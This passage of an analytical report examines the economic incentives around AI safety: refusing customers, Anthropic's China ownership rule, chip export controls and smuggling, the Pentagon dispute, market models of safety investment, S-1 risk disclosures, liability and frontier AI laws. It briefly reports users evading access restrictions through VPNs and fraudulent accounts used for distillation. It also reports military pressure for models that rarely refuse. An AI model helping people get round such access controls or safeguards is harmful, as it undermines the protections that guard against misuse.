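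Voluntary reports of misuse can also put the most careful companies at a disadvantage. A developer that searches thoroughly will find more misuse and may look more dangerous than a rival that hardly searches. Yet governments rely on these reports. When Meserole told Congress about hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea, he cited Google's and Anthropic's publications.

A law that required every developer to report serious misuse would reduce this disadvantage if it also required them to look for it. But the Forum warns that companies will share less with each other if a voluntary warning can trigger a legal duty to report. It recommends limiting mandatory reports to clearly defined incidents and leaving near misses and early warnings to voluntary channels.

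## Refusing customers, chip sales and military uses

No developer wants to sell to hackers or to customers who would distill its models. But other risky customers bring in significant revenue, and a company that turns one away can expect a rival to make the sale.

### The replacement problem

An AI company might turn down a $200 million contract because it fears what the customer would do with its model. If there is a 90% chance that a rival will supply the same thing, refusing prevents only a tenth of the expected harm. If the contract would have earned the company $50 million in profit and done $300 million of harm to others, refusing costs the company $50 million and prevents an expected $30 million of harm. Even a company that cared as much about other people's losses as about its own profit would sign, unless it also valued the profit its rival would make.

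For the country, refusing is still the better choice. If the rival steps in, it earns the $50 million instead, so on average the country loses only $5 million of profit and avoids $30 million of harm. (This leaves out whatever the customer gains from the contract.)

A technical lead makes refusal more effective until a rival catches up. If the company's model is so good that a refused customer has only a 40% chance of finding an equal replacement, refusing prevents $180 million of harm on average.

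Refusal also achieves more when rivals refuse too. Suppose three rivals could do the work and each has a 54% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one agrees is about 90%. If one of them rules out the work, the chance falls to 79%, and if two do, to 54%. The customer is certain to have no supplier only if all three refuse. The last company left has the most influence over the result, but it also has the strongest incentive to agree, because a customer with no other supplier will pay more.

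A company that refuses a contract worth $50 million in profit loses nothing if the refusal attracts other customers who bring in as much. But a powerful customer can punish the company for refusing, and the company then loses more than the profit from the contract.

Companies sometimes use the replacement problem to argue for staying involved. If there is a 90% chance that a more careless rival takes the contract and does $400 million of harm, the expected harm after a refusal is $360 million, which is more than if the company had signed. This argument can be correct, but any company that wants the contract has an incentive to make it.

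### Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership

Anthropic didn't sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies got access through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 Anthropic changed its terms of service to stop this (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). It now refuses any organisation controlled by a company from a region it doesn't serve, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies. A Singapore company with a 60% owner in Beijing therefore lost access. A joint venture with a 49% Chinese stake passes the percentage test, but Anthropic can still refuse it if the Chinese partner controls it in some other way.

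Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. It also feared that these customers would use Claude to improve their own models, including through distillation, and then compete with American companies abroad.

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning that much every day or two, but it was much smaller when it made the decision.

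According to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), no American AI company had barred Chinese-owned customers before Anthropic did. OpenAI already kept ChatGPT out of China, as Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes, but that restriction depends on where the customer is rather than who owns it. There is no public sign that OpenAI or Google has since adopted a similar ownership rule. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore could therefore turn to either of them, or to a Chinese model, for a replacement.

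Some customers evaded the restrictions. RTÉ reported that some people in China reach American chatbots through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups* named Alibaba among the companies that the new rule could affect. Anthropic alleges that the following spring, Alibaba used fraudulent accounts to run its huge distillation campaign. The rule probably stopped honest customers more reliably than dishonest ones. It may still have made Claude less useful to Chinese companies, because a public product is hard to build on accounts that Anthropic could close at any time.

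### Who gains from chip controls

Export controls on chips set Nvidia's interests against those of at least some of its customers. Nvidia loses sales when the government forbids it to supply Chinese customers. A company that trains models can benefit from the same ban, which weakens Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for everyone else. Google has interests on both sides because it designs chips and trains Gemini.

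Anthropic has lobbied for tighter controls. In *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, it calls on policymakers to close loopholes in the rules and act against distillation. It thinks these measures could secure American developers a lead of 12 to 24 months. One loophole concerns rented computing power. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

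Nvidia, by contrast, has lobbied against restrictions on chip sales to China. In December 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and several Republican senators and argued that such restrictions would only benefit Chinese companies such as Huawei. The same day, Bloomberg reported that Congress planned to drop limits on chip exports from the annual defence bill, and called this a win for Nvidia's lobbying. Six senators from both parties responded with a separate bill to block licences for more powerful chips for at least 30 months. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) also reports that, according to Trump, Nvidia and its competitor AMD had agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from high-end chip sales to China in return for export approvals. Such an arrangement gives the government a financial interest in sales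 it regulates.

Nvidia argues that if it doesn't sell the chips, Huawei will, which is a form of the replacement problem. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. If Chinese customers would buy a fifth of Nvidia's output when allowed to, Huawei's entire 2026 production would replace only a fifth of what they lost under the controls, and Huawei would have made many of those chips anyway. So in the short term, the controls are much harder to get around than a single company's refusal.

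Over a longer period, Nvidia's argument is stronger. A ban on American chips guarantees Chinese chipmakers customers at home, which makes it easier for them to raise money. Moore Threads, a Chinese chip designer, raised about $1.1 billion in a share offering in December 2025, and its shares rose 500% on the first day of trading. Anthropic replies that China began its largest chip programmes years before the controls and still can't make the best chips in large numbers. Neither company is neutral. The Republican senator John Kennedy said he didn't consider Huang an "objective, credible source" on sales to China, and Anthropic has an interest in keeping chips from its competitors.

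### Smuggled chips

In 2024, the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that bought Nvidia chips. Investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia's general counsel made that decision after some inspections of shipments were blocked.

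Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said Nvidia had complied with all American export controls and had not knowingly diverted any chips. Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but it and the Justice Department were still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, Newsweek reported that month.

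Senators also questioned Huang about his affair with a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He denied giving her sensitive information and said he hadn't believed she was a spy.

Huang blamed the smuggling on a complicated supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into machines and sell those to data centres and cloud companies. Nvidia may have received its money several sales before a machine reaches China. This makes diversion hard to trace and gives a seller little commercial reason to try. After hearing from Nvidia's general counsel, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the company probably had the controls of a video game chipmaker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

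The size of a penalty matters less than the chance of facing it. Imagine a chip seller that would earn $200 million from an order it suspects is going to China. If the authorities have a 5% chance of catching it, the fine would have to be $4 billion to cancel out the expected gain. If location tracking in the chips raised that chance to 50%, a $400 million fine would be enough. Under heavy political pressure, Nvidia has announced plans to use tracking software called Fleet Intelligence, appoint a new chief compliance officer and set up a board committee on export controls, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. Two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would add controls on chip exports.

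### The Pentagon's terms

In July 2025 the Pentagon hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Three possible replacements for Anthropic were therefore already working for the Pentagon. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million.

The Pentagon had started using Claude under a special usage policy that March. In September it insisted on access to Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to its court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Amodei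 on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic said that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. It considered mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, the company added that, as far as it knew, the two exceptions had not affected any government mission.

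The government did much more than find another supplier. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had never publicly applied to an American company. He also implied that companies doing business with the military could no longer do business with Anthropic. The formal letter, which arrived on March 4, was narrower. According to *A statement from Dario Amodei*, it covered only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon. Amodei offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost until it had switched suppliers.

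The threat to Anthropic's other business was much more serious than losing the contract. If the designation drove away customers who account for 5% of revenue, Anthropic would lose about $3.4 billion a year at its third-quarter pace, 17 times the contract's maximum value. Anthropic warned in court that the designation could cost it billions of dollars in lost business and reputational damage, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*.

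### What competitors signed

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic. It described the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and claimed that they gave better protection than Anthropic's original contract.

| Subject | Anthropic's condition | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| General use | All lawful uses apart from the two exceptions | All lawful purposes |
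| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data |
| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |

The surveillance terms Anthropic sought and those OpenAI accepted are similar, partly because OpenAI added the clearest wording on March 2, after the original deal. The weapons terms differ more. Anthropic wanted a ban that would apply even if the government allowed such weapons, while OpenAI's contract relies on the government's own requirements. OpenAI says the contract fixes those requirements as they stood when it signed, so a later change in policy would not loosen them.

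OpenAI also relies on technical control, running the model on cloud servers with its own safeguards and keeping staff with security clearances involved. It argues that cloud deployment guards against use in fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on the weapon itself. This protection would be weaker if such a weapon could rely on a cloud connection. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", which suggests that pressure on safeguards continued after the contract.

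OpenAI took over its rival's work but defended the rival's right to negotiate. It told the government that it opposed the designation and asked officials to offer all AI companies the same terms.

By May 1, eight companies had agreements for "lawful operational use" of their technology on classified networks: Google, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the startup Reflection. Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) reports that hundreds of Google employees had urged their chief executive that week to refuse classified work. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) cites a source who said at least one contract called for human oversight when AI systems act autonomously or semi-autonomously. In June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI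 workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic's refusal therefore didn't keep advanced AI from the military, but it may have influenced the contract terms. The public dispute pressured OpenAI to show that its contract had limits, and OpenAI strengthened the wording within days. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much of this would have happened anyway. The dispute also showed other suppliers how severely the government might penalize them for refusing.

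Anthropic also gained some customers. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart in the days after the dispute became public, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. About 830,000 new subscribers at $20 a month would bring in $200 million a year. But many people who download an app never pay for it, and some of the new subscribers might have chosen Claude without the dispute.

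### The Pentagon's case and the courts

The Pentagon argues that private companies shouldn't restrict military operations. Elected leaders and the officers who answer to them are responsible for decisions in war, and the law already limits what they may do. If a supplier can add its own limits, a commander may discover during an operation that a tool won't carry out a lawful order. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's control over critical technology can create such a risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage.

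Relying on one company makes this worse. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it would have been irresponsible to depend on a single supplier. That is a good reason to hire several companies and to drop one whose terms the Pentagon dislikes, but it doesn't by itself justify damaging that company's other business.

Two courts have ruled differently on the government's supply chain designation of Anthropic, each under a different law. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco called the designation "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly and had based its assessment on a misunderstanding of how the company's technology works. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that Anthropic won on four of its five claims.

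On September 25, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The law at issue there covers manipulation by "any person", while the law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an adversary, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter. It thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the military considered necessary and allowed under its contract, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law didn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

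The judges therefore disagreed about whether a company's openly declared limit can count as manipulation. If it can, any supplier that builds restrictions into a product for the military risks exclusion. Otherwise, the Pentagon has to treat the disagreement as a commercial one, though it can still buy elsewhere, as Lin's ruling allowed.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Contractors can still use Claude for other customers, and the Washington ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using it. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted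 that the full court would probably agree to hear it.

Anthropic kept growing despite the dispute, but a company with a weaker product or more reliance on government work might not. Anthropic still warned investors before its share listing that government actions could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

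### Why foreign buyers worry

Customers outside the United States face the risk that a supplier may have to refuse them. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, in June 2026, businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning. Some companies that relied on the models in their daily work had to stop mid-task, usually without a right to compensation. Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos. Other foreign customers regained access to Fable, the more widely used model, on July 1, with tighter safeguards.

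Woodward and Rogoyski cite legal commentators who say the US government had never enforced export controls against access to a running AI model. Until then, using American software from abroad had generally not counted as an export. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. Other leading developers have reportedly accepted the US government's right to approve customers for their most advanced systems, so switching from Claude to GPT or Gemini may not remove the risk of losing access.

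Suppose an American model is worth $5 million a year more to a foreign bank than an open-weight model on the bank's own servers, but a sudden cut-off would cost the bank $40 million. The bank should choose the American model as long as it thinks the yearly chance of a cut-off is below 12.5%. If a backup system costs $1 million a year and reduces the damage to $10 million, the bank can accept a chance of up to 40%. Many buyers may therefore keep their American supplier and pay for a backup, but a tested backup also makes it easier to leave later.

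Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. Russia revived its own and China built another, and the three together cost tens of billions of dollars. But a country that trains its own AI model has to keep paying to stay close to the leaders, while a navigation system does the same job for decades. The United States and China also control about 90% of the computing power for the most advanced AI systems, so most countries can't simply build a replacement.

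Open-weight models are the easiest alternative, since nobody can switch off a copy that a customer already has. Most of the best ones are Chinese, and China could also stop its companies from releasing future versions.

Anthropic's growth in the third quarter suggests that customers didn't leave in large numbers after the cut-off, though governments and large companies can take years to change suppliers. Any damage to trust would also affect American developers whose models the June order didn't cover. A developer can offer its foreign customers refunds, or a smaller model to run on their own machines, but it can't promise to keep serving them if its government orders it to stop.

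## What buyers, investors, insurers and lawmakers reward

Customers, investors, insurers, employees and governments can offset some of what a company spends on precautions. Lawmakers can also impose the same costs on its competitors.

### Customers who ask for security

CNAS divides demand for AI into four markets: businesses, governments, consumers and the developers' own use of their models. It expects businesses and governments to care most about safety, because they tend to avoid risk. Consumers often can't judge how safe a product is, and some of the harm they cause falls on other people. When a developer uses a model internally, no customer checks it, so CNAS wants developers to tell the government about severe risks from that use.

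Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead in June largely to its early focus on business customers. This fits the idea that cautious buyers prefer a careful developer, but these customers may have chosen Anthropic for what its models could do.

Evidence from Vercel, a platform that passes programmers' requests to different models, is less encouraging. Open models processed more than half of the text there in August 2026, up from 13% in April, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Customers chose these models even though anyone with the right skills can remove their safeguards. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending on Vercel, so some customers pay a lot for a closed model. But the figures don't separate spending on security from spending on ability, and there is little public evidence on what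 buyers would pay for security alone.

Business customers can also dislike a precaution. A bank may want its supplier to delete its data quickly, but an AI developer needs to keep records to look for spies among its users. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) mentions data retention problems with the Fable model when he explains Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth.

Governments can set security conditions for everything they buy. American agencies already do this for cloud services through the FedRAMP programme, and CNAS recommends using government purchasing to create demand for safe AI. But one contract rarely pays for the strongest defences. In the earlier example of a $1 billion security measure, the developer was left $0.6 billion a year short, three times the maximum value of Anthropic's Pentagon contract. The Pentagon dispute also showed that a government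 can want secure models and still punish a supplier that limits their use.

### How a safer model can earn higher fees

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out how much safety a market pays for when one developer supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The AI model lowers an agency's costs but occasionally gives bad advice, which leads to fines or lost reputation for the agency. The developer bears none of these losses. The analysis covers such everyday failures, not catastrophes.

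The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The developer chooses how much safety training to do.
2. It bargains with each firm over the fee.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The firms compete for customers.

The developer invests because a safer model is worth more to the firms, and it collects part of the difference in its fees.

Each firm aims for the level of safety at which a little more training would cost as much as it saves. Tsoy's formula for this target is:

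(βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

- β (beta) measures how quickly accidents become rarer with more training.
- b is the extra cost of accidents when a model has had only basic training.
- A measures how much profit a firm loses when its costs rise.
- λ (lambda) is the price of a unit of training.

If the safety target is 100 units and the developer's training provides 60, the firm adds 40. If the developer raises its contribution to 80, the firm adds 20. The developer's extra work saves the firm money but doesn't make its products safer unless the developer's total contribution exceeds 100.

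Competition makes each firm spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. With five firms selling fairly similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a small cut in costs is worth about 3.7 times as much to one firm as to the industry, because most of the firm's gain comes from taking its rivals' customers. If β is 1, each firm aims for nearly twice the level of safety that would maximise the industry's profit.

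But more competitors also leave each firm with fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training, so they don't necessarily make the products safer. In the same example, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's target by about a fifth.

The developer, by contrast, may invest too little, because its training helps every firm at once but it receives only part of the gain. Suppose it gets half of what there is to bargain over, and needs four times as much data to double the value of its training to the firms. As long as the firms still add training of their own, the developer then does only about a quarter of the training that would maximise everyone's joint profit.

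That figure assumes a flat subscription. If the developer charges by the amount of text processed, it does only about an eighth. Each dollar of these fees lowers a firm's profit by about $1.41, because higher running costs also drive some of its customers to rivals. The firm therefore agrees to pay less, and the developer gains less from making the model safer. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage fees, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

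In Tsoy's analysis, a minimum standard for the developer's model never lowers total safety. A moderate standard raises the industry's profit while the firms still add training, because the developer does work once that each firm would otherwise repeat. A standard that is too strict can drive the developer out of the market. Dividing existing liability differently between the developer and the firms changes only the fees, since the developer passes on its share.

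Tsoy finds that having several developers would lower fees without changing the amount of safety, but only if switching between them is costly. AI customers switch easily, so this result may not hold for them. With open-weight models, total safety is generally lower because no developer is paid to make shared improvements.

All of these incentives come from harm to the developer's customers. If a foreign intelligence service copied the model's weights, the travel agencies might never notice, so they have no reason to pay a higher fee to prevent it.

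### What Anthropic told investors

Before selling shares to the American public, a company files a registration statement called an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors can sue over false statements and important omissions, and National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that SEC staff may ask for a fuller discussion of risks. An S-1 is therefore often franker than a company's advertising. But a warning mainly protects the company from lawsuits and doesn't require it to take precautions.

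Anthropic's public filing of October 26, 2026 devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. SpaceX devoted 38 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic added more about AI safety in an amended version on November 2.

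Anthropic warns that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. Hürriyet Daily News reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A long delay in releasing new models would therefore leave the company selling only models at least six months old, and models that old now bring in less than a fifth of its revenue.

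Anthropic names governments and its own staff among those who might steal its technology. Spies could apply for jobs under false identities or pressure employees, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic also admits that how well it can verify customers depends on how they access its models, which may limit its ability to keep out malicious users.

Some geopolitical risks are beyond Anthropic's control. Most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing is in Taiwan, and efforts to build enough capacity elsewhere are at an early stage, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A conflict there could cut off Anthropic's supply of chips. The company therefore has a large stake in peace around Taiwan, but safeguards on its models would do little to preserve that peace.

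Other risks to Anthropic come partly from its own precautions. The company warns that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contract protections, even if it wins in court (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). After the government imposed export restrictions in June, Fortune wrote that investors had to ask whether Anthropic's valuation reflected the government's willingness to switch off the company's main product overnight. Investors who worry about this may prefer a company that gives in to the government.

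Anthropic's structure protects its managers from some of that pressure. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders would therefore struggle to make the company drop or adopt a precaution. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

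Investors bought a record amount of Anthropic's stock after reading about its precautions, so the precautions didn't scare them away. It is harder to tell whether the precautions raised or lowered the price investors paid. Before the filing, PitchBook scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and expected the filing's details to move the score to somewhere between 5.5 and 8.5, which left much more room for it to fall than to rise. PitchBook was judging how clear and stable the governance structure was, not how safe the models were.

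### Insurers, courts and employees

Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes others, and insurance can turn that risk into a regular premium. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to charge careless companies more, or to refuse to cover them until they improve.

In the first section's example, a developer declined to spend $50 million a year on security because this would reduce its own expected losses by only $32 million, although it would also reduce other people's by $128 million. If the developer were liable for 15% of other people's losses, the security would save it another $19 million, enough to justify the spending. But victims would have to show that an attack was carried out with the stolen model. If they could prove this in only one case in five, the developer would have to pay 75% of the losses in those cases to have the same incentive.

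Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. CNAS recommends that legislators support the growth of AI insurance and settle who is liable before an accident happens. There is no good public evidence so far that insurers charge frontier developers less for protecting their model weights better.

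Employees can reward a company by accepting lower pay. If 100 researchers each took $500,000 a year less to work for a developer they trusted, the developer would save the $50 million that the security costs. Amodei's account of competitors copying practices that attracted recruits suggests that this effect exists, but we can't tell from it how large the effect is. Employees' influence also has limits. Google signed its Pentagon agreement despite protests from hundreds of its staff.

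### Managing risk in a longer contest

Some analysts argue that careful companies and countries will do better in the long run, even without special rewards. The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which holds that some failures are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts depend closely on each other, because nobody can foresee every way that small faults will combine. Jackson expects AI to cause many such accidents as people build it into already complicated systems.

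The first country or company to develop a very advanced AI would benefit from it for many years, but accidents would reduce the benefits each year. For example, a leader that starts two years early, gains 100 a year and loses 40 to accidents nets 60 a year. A more careful follower that gains the same 100 but loses only 20 nets 80. Eight years after the leader started, both have accumulated 480, and from then on the follower is ahead.

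The argument is stronger for countries, and for businesses that use AI, than for AI developers. A country bears most of the damage from accidents on its territory, but when a developer sells a model, much of the damage can fall on its customers and their neighbours. Jackson also emphasises how people use AI more than how companies build it.

A large early lead could matter more than endurance. As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, Anthropic's central plan is to have its models improve their successors, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If each model speeds up work on the next, a company that falls behind may never catch up, even if it has fewer accidents. Jackson's scenarios instead assume a long middle period in which AI brings large benefits and repeated damage, and no company wins early.

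The number of companies also matters for national security. CNAS warns that a single dominant supplier could become too big to fail, which would weaken the government's power over it. Having many suppliers would make it harder for the government to control access to dangerous models and for the companies to agree on safety practices. CNAS therefore wants clearer guidance on how much concentration is acceptable and when competitors may cooperate. It also recommends supporting safe American open-weight models, so that buyers who want an open-weight model don't have to choose a Chinese one.

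### How laws put rivals under the same rules

A common rule spares a careful company most of the cost of falling behind, and a law can impose one.

California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws for frontier developers, modelled partly on the companies' own safety frameworks.

| Law | Main duties | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover the security of unreleased weights | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
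| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| The EU's AI Act, with a code of practice | Assess and reduce the most serious risks and protect the model | 5 days for a serious security breach, under the code | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's AI code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it meets the AI Act's binding requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

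A $1 million fine would equal about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If revenue continued at that pace, a fine of 3% of yearly revenue, which the European Commission has been able to impose since August 2026, would be about $2 billion.

The laws also differ on when companies must report the theft of model weights. The EU code requires them to report it as a serious security breach. California counts it as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so its law would not require a company to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied a model and used it only for spying.

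California also lets each company write its own framework. A careful company's rivals can therefore promise less than it does, though they have to keep the promises they make. The rules make it harder for a company to quietly abandon a precaution, but they don't require every company to adopt it.

*The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, describes three major proposals that were pending in Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

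- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would let the government act against a dangerous model, but it contains no binding federal safety standards that every developer would have to meet.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

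If the regulator made security a condition of approval, a developer that skipped its security work might have to wait while a better-prepared rival released its model. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would make companies pay for some of the damage they cause, though it might not apply when a thief deliberately misuses a stolen model. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, which is as long as the whole takeoff period lasts in Gan's main example of three racing companies.

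### Do the leading companies want rules to protect themselves?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve their own interests at the public's expense. He said the resulting state laws were hurting startups.

The charge is plausible because many costs of regulation don't grow with a company's size. A $20 million compliance department would cost Anthropic 0.03% of its yearly revenue at its third-quarter pace, but would cost a startup that earns $100 million 20% of its revenue. Some rules could also shut out open-weight models altogether, since their developers can't monitor users or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

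Anthropic's own filing supports both sides. A law requiring competitors to adopt the same safeguards would improve Anthropic's position, but it would also let the company keep safeguards it might otherwise have to weaken. Tsoy similarly finds that a moderate standard can increase an industry's profits and make its products safer.

The details of SB 53 weaken the charge. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so small startups are exempt. The leading companies also disagreed about the bill. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with European or federal rules instead. But the concern about open models remains, because the revenue threshold doesn't help large companies such as Meta or Alibaba if they want to publish a powerful model's weights.

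Telling the motives apart requires looking at rules that would be expensive for the company. A company that mainly wants protection from competitors will support rules it already meets and oppose those that would force it to change. Anthropic recommends security at about SL4 for the industry's most dangerous models but hasn't reached that level itself. If it backed a law with a firm deadline for SL4, inspections and large fines, it would be supporting a heavy expense for itself.

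Records of private lobbying would be even better evidence. Draft amendments and letters to legislators could show whether a company that praises a bill in public tries to remove its penalties in private. They could also show whether it opposes exemptions and free government testing that would ease the burden on small developers without adding much danger. It would also help to know whether the company keeps the precaution if the bill fails. This evidence wouldn't settle whether a rule is worthwhile, since a selfish company can support a good law. Legislators can learn more about that by comparing the harm a rule prevents with the competition it removes.

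## How voluntary safety policies spread and how they were weakened

The new laws for frontier developers borrow from safety frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily. These frameworks are evidence for both kinds of race, because one company's policy spread to a dozen in under three years, and the leading companies then weakened its most burdensome promise.

### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then promises. If a model became able to help someone build a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. If its models improved faster than it could build those safeguards, it would pause training.

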